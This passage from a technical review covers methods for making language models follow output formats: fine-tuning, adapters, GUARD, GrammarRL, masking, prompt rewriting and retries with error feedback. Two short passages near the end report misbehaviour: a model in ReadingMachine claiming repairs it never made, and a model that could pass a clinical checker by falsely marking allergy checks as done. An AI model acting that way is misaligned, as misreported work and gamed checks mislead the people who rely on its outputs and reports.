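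Stricter training takes more computation. Entesari and Fazlyab's method roughly doubles the time per training step because it processes a second batch of examples to check the constraint. In Monsefi and colleagues' work, the better probability estimates added about 12 percent overhead at the standard setting.

Every tuned model also needs its own test, repeated after each retraining. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05 percent, the level the 20-call task requires, a team would need about 6,000 independent outputs with no failures. Masking software needs testing too, but one well-tested program can serve many schemas.

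### Lost abilities

Training for a format can weaken a model's other skills. Lu and colleagues tested their models on mathematics and general knowledge, with the answers in JSON. Imitation training reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.6 to 63.8 percent. When the training data left out general conversation and tool-calling examples, the score fell to 46.0 percent. After reinforcement learning, the score was 88.0 percent.

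The size of this drop is uncertain because the starting score of 85.6 percent is about twice GPT-4o's 41.4 percent on the same test. That is surprising for such a small model and may reflect a problem with the test. Reinforcement learning also lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.38 to 57.99 percent.

Entesari and Fazlyab found a similar drawback in safety training. Before their main experiment, they trained each model on 5,000 safe answers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 28 to 17 percent for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 38 to 25 percent for Qwen-3.5-9B, although each test had only 200 problems.

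The safety training also raised the share of harmful answers for two of the three models, from 43 to 55 percent for the larger Qwen model and from 55 to 79 percent for Llama. Examples of acceptable outputs therefore don't always make a model more compliant, so a developer has to measure the effect.

### Adapters as a cheaper form of fine-tuning

Training an adapter avoids much of the cost of training the full model. A LoRA adapter is a set of small corrections to some of the model's weight matrices. For a $d\times k$ matrix, the correction is the product of a $d\times r$ matrix and an $r\times k$ matrix, so it has $r(d+k)$ weights instead of $dk$. The rank $r$ is usually small.

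Entesari and Fazlyab used rank-32 adapters on three matrices in each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 19 million trainable weights, or 0.24 percent of the model. At two bytes per weight, an adapter is about 38 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A hundred adapters sharing one base model would need about 20 gigabytes instead of the 1,600 needed for a hundred full copies.

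A service can therefore keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. It still has to manage the adapters, and mixing them in one batch adds some work. Adapters also limit damage to other skills, since the service can switch them off for unrelated requests. But Entesari and Fazlyab trained only adapters and their models still lost mathematical accuracy, so a small adapter can do harm while it is active.

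Teams that use adapters still have to collect data and test each task. An adapter also fits only the base model it was trained with, because its corrections depend on that model's weights. A team that changes base models must train and test all its adapters again.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

The provider of a closed model decides when this happens and whether customers can retrain. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On July 2, it extended the restriction to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last step is the cut-off for active customers on January 6, 2027.

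In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quotes an email from the company that describes the change as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". OpenAI gives no reason for the change on its page about it.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, will shut down on January 14, 2027, the same day as GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced the date three months in advance and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers won't be able to tune GPT-6 Luna through the self-serve platform after January 6, so they will have to rely on prompts and masking, or tune a model elsewhere. Customers who want to keep using a retired model can ask OpenAI about dedicated capacity, which may be available in some cases.

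This is one company's decision, and it doesn't affect models with public weights. A team that has downloaded such a model can keep using it and its adapters for as long as the team has suitable hardware. The team needs to retrain only if it chooses to move to a newer model.

### Training a model to pass the check more often

GUARD, a system by Kim and colleagues, combines training with enforcement. It first trains a model $a'$ to approximate the target distribution $g$, then draws complete outputs from $a'$ until one passes the constraint check. Because the check prevents violations, training only has to make valid outputs common without changing their relative odds too much.

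The accepted outputs follow a distribution $g'$, which is $a'$ restricted to valid outputs and rescaled. If $Z'$ is the acceptance rate of the trained model, then $a'(y)=Z'g'(y)$ for every valid output. Substituting this into the divergence gives Kim and colleagues' second theorem:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a')=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g')+\log\frac{1}{Z'}$$

The first term on the right measures the distortion that remains after rejection sampling. The second measures how much retrying is needed, since the average number of attempts is $1/Z'$. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the divergence on the left lowers the upper bound on both.

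In the four-word example, the rule bans "all", and the target probabilities for "the", "your" and "that" are 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. Suppose the trained model assigns them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.16 and still gives "all" a probability of 0.04. The divergence on the left is then about 0.051, of which the retries account for 0.041 and the distortion among valid words accounts for 0.010.

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of training $a'$. In the first, they sampled from the original model $a$, kept the valid outputs and trained $a'$ to imitate them. This is slow when valid outputs are rare. The second method, distributional policy gradient, samples from $a'$ and weights each valid output in proportion to $a(y)/a'(y)$, which corrects for the difference between the two models. As $a'$ improves, more of its samples are valid and training speeds up. They got the best results by starting from a model whose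 prompt already described the rule.

They tested GUARD on two rules that the original models rarely satisfied:

| Rule | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after | Average attempts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-token text contains "amazing" (Gemma-2B) | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 and 2.4 |
| A story with a sad opening ends happily (GPT-2) | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 and 3.3 |

A prompt alone also raised the acceptance rate, but it changed the outputs more than GUARD did. For example, the word "amazing" was spread fairly evenly through the text in the original model's valid outputs. The prompted model tended to put it near the beginning, while GUARD stayed much closer to the original pattern.

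The training budgets were 800,000 samples for the first rule and 1.5 million for the second. GUARD saves about 433 attempts per output on the first rule, so it makes up for the training samples after roughly 1,850 outputs, compared with about 7,600 on the second. These estimates leave out the compute needed to update the weights, but they show why GUARD suits a rule that a service will use many times.

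GUARD still requires training for each task, since a new rule needs a new $a'$. Its guarantee also depends on the checker's accuracy. In the story task, a sentiment classifier decides whether the ending is happy, and GUARD will return a sad ending if the classifier mistakes it for a happy one.

### Training a model to work under a mask

When a mask already guarantees the format, training can focus on choosing between permitted outputs. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with combining masking and greedy decoding. Suppose a model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The program picks the most likely permitted word, "real", and ends up with "real disaster" when the correct answer was "major success".

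GrammarRL trains an adapter to avoid such beginnings, using task inputs without correct answers. For each input $x$, the adapted model generates several candidates under the mask. Beam search, which extends several likely outputs in parallel, supplies one more. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate $y$ without the mask:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{direct}}(x,y)}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}(x,y)}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

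The direct reward is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the candidate, so it favours candidates that preserve the input's information. The two constants put the rewards on the same scale. Training makes a candidate more likely if it scores above the average of the others for the same input. A penalty keeps the adapted model close to the original.

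Scoring without the mask matters because masking can make an unlikely output look probable. If the mask permits only one token at a step, that token's masked probability is 1, even if its unmasked probability is near 0.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific papers and extracting names from text. GrammarRL beat greedy decoding under the same mask by an average of 9.8 points. The largest gain was 22.8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On two of the three tasks, GrammarRL matched or outperformed beam search while generating only one output per request.

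Training needs both rewards. Tuccio and colleagues found that using either one alone could produce worse results than no training at all. With only the direct reward, the model can drift towards generic outputs that are likely but leave out information.

These gains are in answer quality, since the mask already made every output valid. By design, GrammarRL moves the model away from the target distribution $g$, because it favours outputs with higher rewards over those that were only likely under the original model. It moves the extra computation of weighted sampling from each request into training, but the researchers still had to prepare a grammar and train the model for each task.

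Jinwoo Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, goes further and stops teaching the model the rule. In the program fragment `int x = 10; int r =`, a mask can exclude variable names that the program hasn't defined. Ordinary training spends some of the model's capacity on learning to avoid the same names. Let $S$ be the set of permitted tokens after the text $c$, and $p(S\mid c)$ their total probability. The ordinary loss for the correct token $y$ splits into two parts:

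$$-\log p(y\mid c)=-\log p(S\mid c)-\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(S\mid c)}$$

The first part of the ordinary loss penalises probability on forbidden tokens, and the second penalises the wrong choice among permitted ones. Constraint-aware training keeps only the second part. Suppose `x` is correct, `y` is also permitted and `z` is forbidden, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The ordinary loss is 1.204. Constraint-aware training drops the 0.511 that comes from the probability on `z` and keeps the 0.693 that comes from the equal split between `x` and `y`.

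This training fits the masked model directly to the training texts. If the fit were perfect, the masked model would reproduce the distribution of those texts, without the distortion described earlier. However, the training does not discourage forbidden tokens, so the model depends on the mask to block them and may produce them freely if a developer turns the mask off.

Jinwoo Kim also proves that the mask can reduce the model size required. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden state, from which its last layer computes the logits. Suppose that any set of up to $m$ tokens, from a pool of at least $2m+1$, can be permitted at a time. To represent every possible set of preferences among the permitted tokens as precisely as desired, the hidden state needs $2m$ numbers with ordinary training but only $m-1$ with constraint-aware training.

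If two of five names are permitted, for example, and a mask blocks the other three, one number is enough to set any odds between the permitted two. The last layer can give the five names scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times that number. Without a mask, changing the number can only keep this order, reverse it or make all the scores equal, so it can't lift an arbitrary pair above the other three.

An experiment with artificial programs tested the prediction. Each program had 12 permitted variable names out of 61, so the theorem requires 11 numbers with the mask and 24 without it. The constraint-aware models' error fell from 0.01 with 10 numbers to 0.0004 with 11. Ordinary models had errors above 0.8 with fewer than 24 numbers and still 0.054 with 64. Constraint-aware models also did better than ordinary models that applied the same mask only after training.

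The experiment used very small models and an invented language. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which meets the ordinary requirement for up to 2,048 permitted tokens, so this limit is more likely to matter for small models.

### Whether one training run can serve many tasks

A provider can train a model once to read schemas, and every customer benefits. OpenAI did this with the model that scored 93 percent. The schema experiments of Lu and colleagues provide public evidence that the skill transfers, since their larger model's compliance more than doubled on schemas that were not used in training. However, the test and training schemas came from the same sources, so very different schemas might be harder.

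Lu and colleagues also tested their models on function calls from real users, a task outside their schema collection. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.08 percent when it had to follow a JSON Schema and 53.62 percent in its usual tool-calling format. After reinforcement learning on schemas, it scored 70.10 percent. The smaller model scored 64.10 percent after imitation but only 57.00 percent after reinforcement learning. Its imitation data included converted tool-calling examples, which may have helped it on this task.

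General training could plausibly replace many separate training runs for formats, especially when a mask removes the remaining errors in structure. A developer can put a new schema in the prompt and pass the same schema to the masking software, without collecting any examples. OpenAI's original release also let customers use masking with models they had fine-tuned, so they could fine-tune only for the content of the answers.

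The case for avoiding retraining is weaker when the hard part is choosing the right content. GrammarRL improved classification and translation by adapting the model to each task, even though the mask already guaranteed valid outputs. Its tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger general model may need less adaptation.

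## Experiments on prompting, checking and retrying

Prompting, checking and retrying require neither training nor access to a model's logits. Whether they can replace fine-tuning depends on how often the model breaks the rule and how likely another attempt is to succeed.

### How often models break a rule stated in the prompt

Verma's *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 without any masking. To answer a question, each model listed the people, places and other entities involved, gathered facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema, which the prompt included along with an instruction to return only JSON. A program checked every output and, after a failure, sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more attempts.

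The table covers 3,364 attempts, including retries.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long |
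| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned in place of an answer |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Markdown fence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Markdown fence |

A markdown fence is a line of three backticks before and after a piece of code, which makes a chat window display it as code. A program that expects pure JSON can't read fenced output. All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts had a fence, even though the prompt forbade them.

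Most other failures also concerned details. For example, identifiers had to start with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`. Values outside a permitted list caused less than 1 percent of failures.

Some failures depended on how tight the schema's limits were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes exceeded a 250-character limit on one field, by an average of 9 percent. When Verma rechecked the same 178 outputs against a schema with higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. Developers who don't need such a tight limit can raise it to avoid these failures.

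More capable models don't always follow formats better. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce random samples, GPT-5.4 almost never needed a retry on one group of tasks, while the very small Llama-3.2-1B needed one on 68.6 percent of calls. But on text and code tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the highest retry rates, 10.9 percent.

### What happens as rules accumulate

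Compliance falls as the number of rules in a prompt grows. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) kept the writing tasks the same and added up to ten compatible rules that a program could check. In one comparison, 57.4 percent of outputs followed all the rules when there were five, and 21.3 percent when there were ten. Multiplying the success rates for individual rules can produce a drop of this size. A model that follows each rule 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, follows all ten about 22 percent of the time.

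In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five newer models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8 percent of essays with 10 rules, 75.0 percent with 20, 23.8 percent with 40 and none with 80. The other four models also scored below 2 percent at 80 rules. Neither the format of the rules (list, table or plain prose) nor their placement (system prompt or user's message) affected this drop.

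This decline is steeper than multiplication alone would produce. If every group of 10 rules were as easy as the first, Claude Sonnet 5 would have followed all 40 in about 77 percent of essays. Most of the added rules required or banned particular words, and dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay. The decline might be slower with rules that don't take up space in the essay.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, avoided this problem by using rules that don't interact. Each rule was to replace one specific word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini made 95 percent of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, so the number of rules matters even when the rules don't conflict.

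Long conversations make compliance worse. Kutomanov describes an earlier test in which requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22.3 percentage points, which suggests that the rules had lost some of their effect on the output. A mask avoids this problem when a grammar can express the rules, since it blocks banned words just as reliably when the list is long.

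### Rewriting the prompt automatically

A developer can often improve compliance by studying a model's mistakes and revising the prompt. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues automated this process in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026). They asked models to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and return a JSON object with fields for the reasoning and the answer. An output counted as usable only if the JSON was valid and the answer was right.

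| Model | Plain format prompt | Rewritten prompt, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero because they put a markdown fence around every object. A more lenient program found the right answer in 88.4 percent of Gemma's outputs and 95.7 percent of GPT-4o's, slightly more than the rewritten prompts achieved. For these two models, removing the fences with a few lines of code would probably have worked as well as rewriting the prompt.

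The rewriting loop has four steps:

1. The target model solves a set of practice problems using the current prompt.
2. A program checks whether each output is valid JSON and whether the answer is right.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the outputs and results and identifies recurring mistakes and successes.
4. Another call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the prompt to fix the mistakes while keeping what worked.

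The loop produces three new prompts and keeps whichever of these or the original scores best on a separate set of problems. For Gemma, the first rewrite explicitly banned code blocks, and the share of usable outputs on those problems rose from zero to about 80 percent. Haiku 4.5 had ignored a similar ban in Verma's study, so developers need to test an instruction on the model they plan to use.

On MATH, a set of harder problems, the original prompt suggested that Llama write expressions in LaTeX. LaTeX uses many backslashes, which can make JSON invalid unless the model doubles them. The rewritten prompt asked for plain text such as "3/4" or "sqrt(5)". Valid JSON rose from 47.4 to 77.9 percent of outputs, and usable answers from 8.5 to 39.0 percent.

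One run on GSM8K uses 250 problems in each of four rounds, so it makes 1,000 calls to the target model, plus six to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Galeone and colleagues ran the loop five times for each model, using about 5,000 calls on GSM8K and 10,000 on MATH. A service needs to run the loop only once per model and task. The loop also needs problems with known answers, but 250 is far fewer than the 10,000 or more examples in the fine-tuning studies described earlier.

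The loop doesn't always work. One of the five Qwen runs on GSM8K did no better than the original prompt, and two of the five on MATH produced almost no usable answers. When the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompts for Llama, the average on GSM8K fell from 84.2 to 61.0 percent, and three of the five runs scored below 50 percent. A team would need to run the loop several times and test the result, as it would with fine-tuning.

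Galeone and colleagues also tried masking on the three smaller models. It was slower, and its best scores were 52.5 percent for Llama, 22.9 percent for Gemma and 46.9 percent for Qwen. However, the prompts in these runs didn't tell the models to write JSON, and only the mask enforced the format. The results therefore don't show how masking performs with a good format prompt.

### Renaming fields to suit the model

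Developers can also adapt the schema to the model. To call a tool, such as a weather service, a model has to write the tool's name and parameters. Small models sometimes write a plausible name that isn't on the list they were given. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reduced such errors by giving the tools and their parameters names that the model tends to produce.

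The PA-Tool method shows the model a description of each tool and asks it for a name 32 times. It then counts how many of the other suggestions are spelled similarly to each one, and picks the name with the most near matches. For example, it renamed a calorie-counting tool from `DietTool` to `diet_insights`. The application keeps a table of old and new names, so the tools themselves don't change. Renaming all the tools in a benchmark took 8 to 16 seconds on one graphics processor.

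On MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools, renaming raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 78.7 to 88.3 percent on tasks that need more than one tool. Across three types of task, the number of invented tool names fell by 80 percent. The benefits were less consistent for larger models. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the multi-tool tasks rose from 72.2 to 84.3 percent, but Llama-3.3-70B's fell slightly.

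Lee and colleagues also compared renaming with fine-tuning on about 2,500 examples, using a fifth of the benchmark as the test set.

| Task for Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Renamed tools | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing several tools | 79.8% | 89.9% | 82.8% |
| Recognising that no tool fits | 55.1% | 67.2% | 57.1% |
| Choosing a tool for a given situation | 71.1% | 75.9% | 77.6% |

Renaming, which requires no training, did better than fine-tuning on two of the three tasks, but fine-tuning did better on choosing a tool for a given situation. Doubling the training data raised the fine-tuned model's score on that task to 80.3 percent.

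A mask can completely prevent invented tool names by permitting only names on the list. But when Lee and colleagues tested this, Qwen2.5-3B became worse at recognising that no tool fitted. It correctly answered "None" 83.6 percent of the time without the mask and 60.9 percent with it, even though the mask permitted "None". The researchers suggest that the list of permitted names biased the model towards choosing a tool.

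Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.6 to 72.3 percent on the same task. The mask also raised Qwen's accuracy at choosing between similar tools from 48.7 to 65.9 percent. Adding an option to decline therefore does not ensure that a model uses it correctly, so developers should test separately whether it does.

### The arithmetic of retries

If a model breaks a rule 7 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is

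$$0.07^3 \approx 0.00034$$

or about 0.03 percent. The average number of attempts is only 1.07. Retrying would then turn the 93 percent compliance that OpenAI reported for its trained model in 2024 into 99.97 percent at almost no cost.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 7 percent chance of failure, but some requests are harder than others. If $f$ is the chance of failure for a particular request, the expected share of requests that still fail after three attempts is the average of $f^3$ over all requests. This is never smaller than the cube of the average $f$, and it can be far larger.

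| Source of the 7 percent | Left after three attempts | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 7% of the time | 0.03% | 343 |
| 5% of requests always fail, the rest fail 2.1% of the time | 5.0% | about 50,000 |
| 7% of requests always fail | 7.0% | 70,000 |

A single compliance rate can't tell a developer which row applies. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, prove a general formula for the second attempt. Let $q$ be the chance of success for a particular request and $p_1$ its average over all requests. After one failure, the average chance of success is

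$$p_2=p_1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{1-p_1}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the variance of $q$, a measure of how much requests differ. In the second row of the table, $p_1$ is 0.93 and $p_2$ is only about 0.28, because most of the requests that failed once will always fail.

Cui and colleagues found that in six image-editing models, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17 to 53 percent as often as a first attempt. One model succeeded on 67 percent of first attempts but only 15 percent of retries. A different model succeeded on 45 percent of the edits that the first had failed, so switching models can help more than retrying with the same one. These rates may not hold for text, but the formula applies to any system in which attempts at the same request are independent.

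*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) points out that retrying with the same prompt doesn't help at temperature zero. A higher temperature helps little if the model almost always makes the same mistake. Gemma's fences are an extreme case. Under the plain prompt, it put a fence around all 1,319 of its test outputs, so repeating the prompt would probably have changed nothing.

Retrying can work even when first attempts usually fail. In an experiment from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model solved 8 percent of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplications of seven or more digits, it never succeeded in 32 attempts. A team can retry a sample of failed requests to find out whether retrying works for its task.

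### Feeding the error back to the model

A retry is more useful if the prompt changes. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write structured records for 320 clinical cases. The prompt already included the schema and two examples, and 89.0 percent of the 960 records complied. Many failures came from using conventions of medical writing, such as "BD" for twice a day when the schema required "BID".

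After each failure, a program sent the model a list of the wrong fields and the rules they broke. The first round of repairs fixed 77 of the 106 faulty records, the second fixed 19 of the remaining 29, and the third fixed none of the last 10. Compliance reached 99.0 percent, and the model averaged fewer than 1.3 calls per record. If failures had been independent, four attempts would have left fewer than one faulty record among the 960.

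One persistent failure was the dosage unit "mg/kg/hour". The schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units", none of which can express a dose by body weight and time. The model could satisfy the checker only by writing something less accurate, and a mask would have forced it to do so on the first attempt. In such a case, the developer needs to fix the schema.

Haiku 4.5 also repaired most of its failures in Verma's study. After an error message, 240 of the 475 fenced outputs passed on the second attempt, and 451 passed eventually. The other 24 had text that was too long in both the first and final attempts. The first error message reported only unreadable JSON, so the model received no message about length until it had removed the fence. Verma suggests removing the fence before checking the object, so that the first message can report excess length, but didn't test this.

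These repairs took many extra attempts. Haiku 4.5 used 9.36 attempts for each question it completed, compared with a minimum of three, one for each step. Seven of the nine models completed every question. Neither Verma nor Shen tested retries without error messages, so their results don't show how much the messages helped.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, compared different error messages directly. Two models had to solve 50 simple text adventure games by writing a short list of commands, with at most four calls per game. The basic message said only that a command wasn't allowed. More detailed versions added the location of the error and the rejected command, with or without a list of allowed commands.

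| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and allowed commands | 72% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of allowed commands. The same information in ordinary sentences worked almost as well as JSON. In a smaller test on 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight solved no additional games with the basic message. A schema checker can often help in the same way by listing the permitted values for a field, but no such list exists for a rule about tone or medical advice.

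Models can also fail to act on a clear message. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that sorts the contents of documents into themes and asks a model to revise any theme that fails a check. The model repeatedly returned the same failing themes. When the system asked for an explanation of the repairs, the model sometimes reported changes it hadn't made. A program therefore has to check the repaired output itself rather than rely on the model's account.

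### Errors that a format check misses

Retrying until an output passes enforces only what the checker tests. Shen's checker would accept a diagnosis code that has the right form but doesn't exist. It also required "true" in two fields that recorded whether someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions. If a model correctly wrote "false", the program would return an error for the model to correct. The model could then pass by changing the word to "true", even if no one had made the check.

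Tests of content can miss errors too. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 programming tasks and used one test per task to decide whether it should try again. All 15 programs passed that test, so the loop did not repair the one that failed the full set of hidden tests. In the mathematics study by Galeone and colleagues, 1.5 to 1.8 percent of the remaining failures with rewritten prompts were valid objects in which the reasoning reached the right answer but the answer field contained a different one.

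Using a model as the checker introduces a different problem, because the model can accept outputs that break the rules. In the test by Harada and colleagues, a program found that 21.3 percent of outputs followed all ten rules, while GPT-4o judged that 65.7 percent did. GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 56 percent of the outputs that broke a rule, and a loop with this checker would not have retried them.

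Retrying gives such a checker more chances to accept a bad output. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad outputs, and the model can't produce a good one for a certain request. After ten attempts, there is an 18 percent chance that the checker has accepted a bad output. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in image editing. A second, independent judge also accepted 84 to 93 percent of the edits that passed on the first attempt, but only 51 to 75 percent of those that passed after a failure.

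## Experiments on whether masking changes the quality of answers

A masked output can parse and still contain the wrong answer. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether masking makes wrong answers more common. The no-harm theorem rules this out when the mask permits the correct answer and nothing else changes, so much of the dispute is about what else changed in the experiments where answers got worse.

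### How the dispute began

The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues asked several models for answers in JSON, XML and YAML. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a paper on failures of structured reasoning, they found that these instructions made models' reasoning significantly worse and that stricter formats worsened it more. dottxt, the company that develops the masking program Outlines, replied in 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, which argued that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for free and structured answers weren't equivalent. If one prompt gives the model more room to work through a problem, that alone may explain the difference in accuracy, without any effect from the mask.

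Schall and de Melo reported further losses in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, presented at the RANLP conference in 2025. Reddy and colleagues cite it and two other reports as evidence that hard constraints reduce performance by 10 to 30 percent. However, *Capacity, Not Format* cites a 2026 causal analysis that found no effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, who published a method called CRANE in 2025, give a theoretical reason to expect worse answers when the format leaves no room for reasoning. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the grammar permits only a finite set of answers, such as "true" and "false", the model has to solve the whole problem within a few tokens. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle.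 Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation.

CRANE therefore adds grammar rules that let the model reason freely between the structured parts. Reddy and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the structure has to start with the first token, as in many tool calls.

### The constraint tax

*The Constraint Tax* measured such losses in May 2026 and gave them their name. It defines the tax as

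$$\text{tax}=\max(0,\ \text{accuracy of the baseline}-\text{accuracy under the constraint})$$

so any gain from a constraint counts as a tax of zero. The main experiment gave 1,000 simple problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON. In another, a mask enforced an object containing only the answer.

| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a mask |
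|---|---|---|
| Valid object | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in a valid object or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid object | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With masking, answer accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points, but the share of outputs that were both correct and valid fell by only 1 point. Most of the lost correct answers were in invalid outputs that the application couldn't have read anyway. On two-step arithmetic, for example, the prompt alone produced the correct answer 32.2 percent of the time, but only 3.3 percent of its outputs were both correct and valid. With masking, both figures were 5.3 percent.

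On a task that asks which person holds an object after a series of swaps, masking lowered accuracy from 29.0 to 16.5 percent. Repaired formatting can't explain this change, because 98.7 percent of the outputs were already valid without the mask. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy across all the tasks also fell with masking, from 39.0 to 23.7 percent.

These weak models scored 36.8 percent on true-or-false logic questions without the mask and 33.3 percent with it, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The effect varied by model. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20.0 points of answer accuracy with the mask, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained because its unmasked JSON was so poor.

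### Separating the prompt from the mask

An experiment that starts requesting JSON and enforcing it at the same time doesn't show how much each change affects the answers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested the changes one at a time. They compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format, then kept that prompt and added a mask. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

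Six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters averaged 61.5 percent accuracy on free-form answers, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when the mask was also applied. The prompt alone caused a statistically significant change in 36 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. Only 3 combinations changed significantly with the mask but not with the prompt alone.

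The researchers recovered answers from broken outputs wherever they could, so repairing formats did not raise masking's score. Masking lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. That would usually be a large net gain for an application that discards invalid objects.

The losses on the mathematics problems were larger than the average. Qwen3-8B scored 9.1 points lower when asked for JSON than when answering in free form, and 15.6 points lower when JSON was enforced. For SmolLM3-3B, the losses were 11.9 and 22.8 points.

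The prompt may affect answer quality by changing the length of the answers. About 71 percent of structured outputs were shorter than the free-form answer to the same question, and the median difference across all outputs was 162 tokens. The models were most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the format changed the length of their output the most. This pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask, so the request for a format probably caused it.

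Some newer commercial models did not have this problem. Requesting a format raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. JSON masks did not harm the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.1 Fast on any of the three tasks.

But GPT-5.4 nano did badly with other kinds of mask. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 59.4 points when a mask enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. With the same prompt and mask, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5 percent and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent. *The Format Tax* suggests that OpenAI had trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON.

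### Matched prompts and formats

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues came closer to an equal comparison by changing only the mask and keeping the prompt and expected format the same. They also distinguished a mask that enforces the format from one that also limits the answer. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of four names, so the second mask required exactly four letters.

| Model and place of the reasoning | No mask | Format mask | Format mask and four-letter limit |
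|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, inside the JSON object | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, inside the JSON object | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 2-9B, inside the JSON object | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B, inside the JSON object | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
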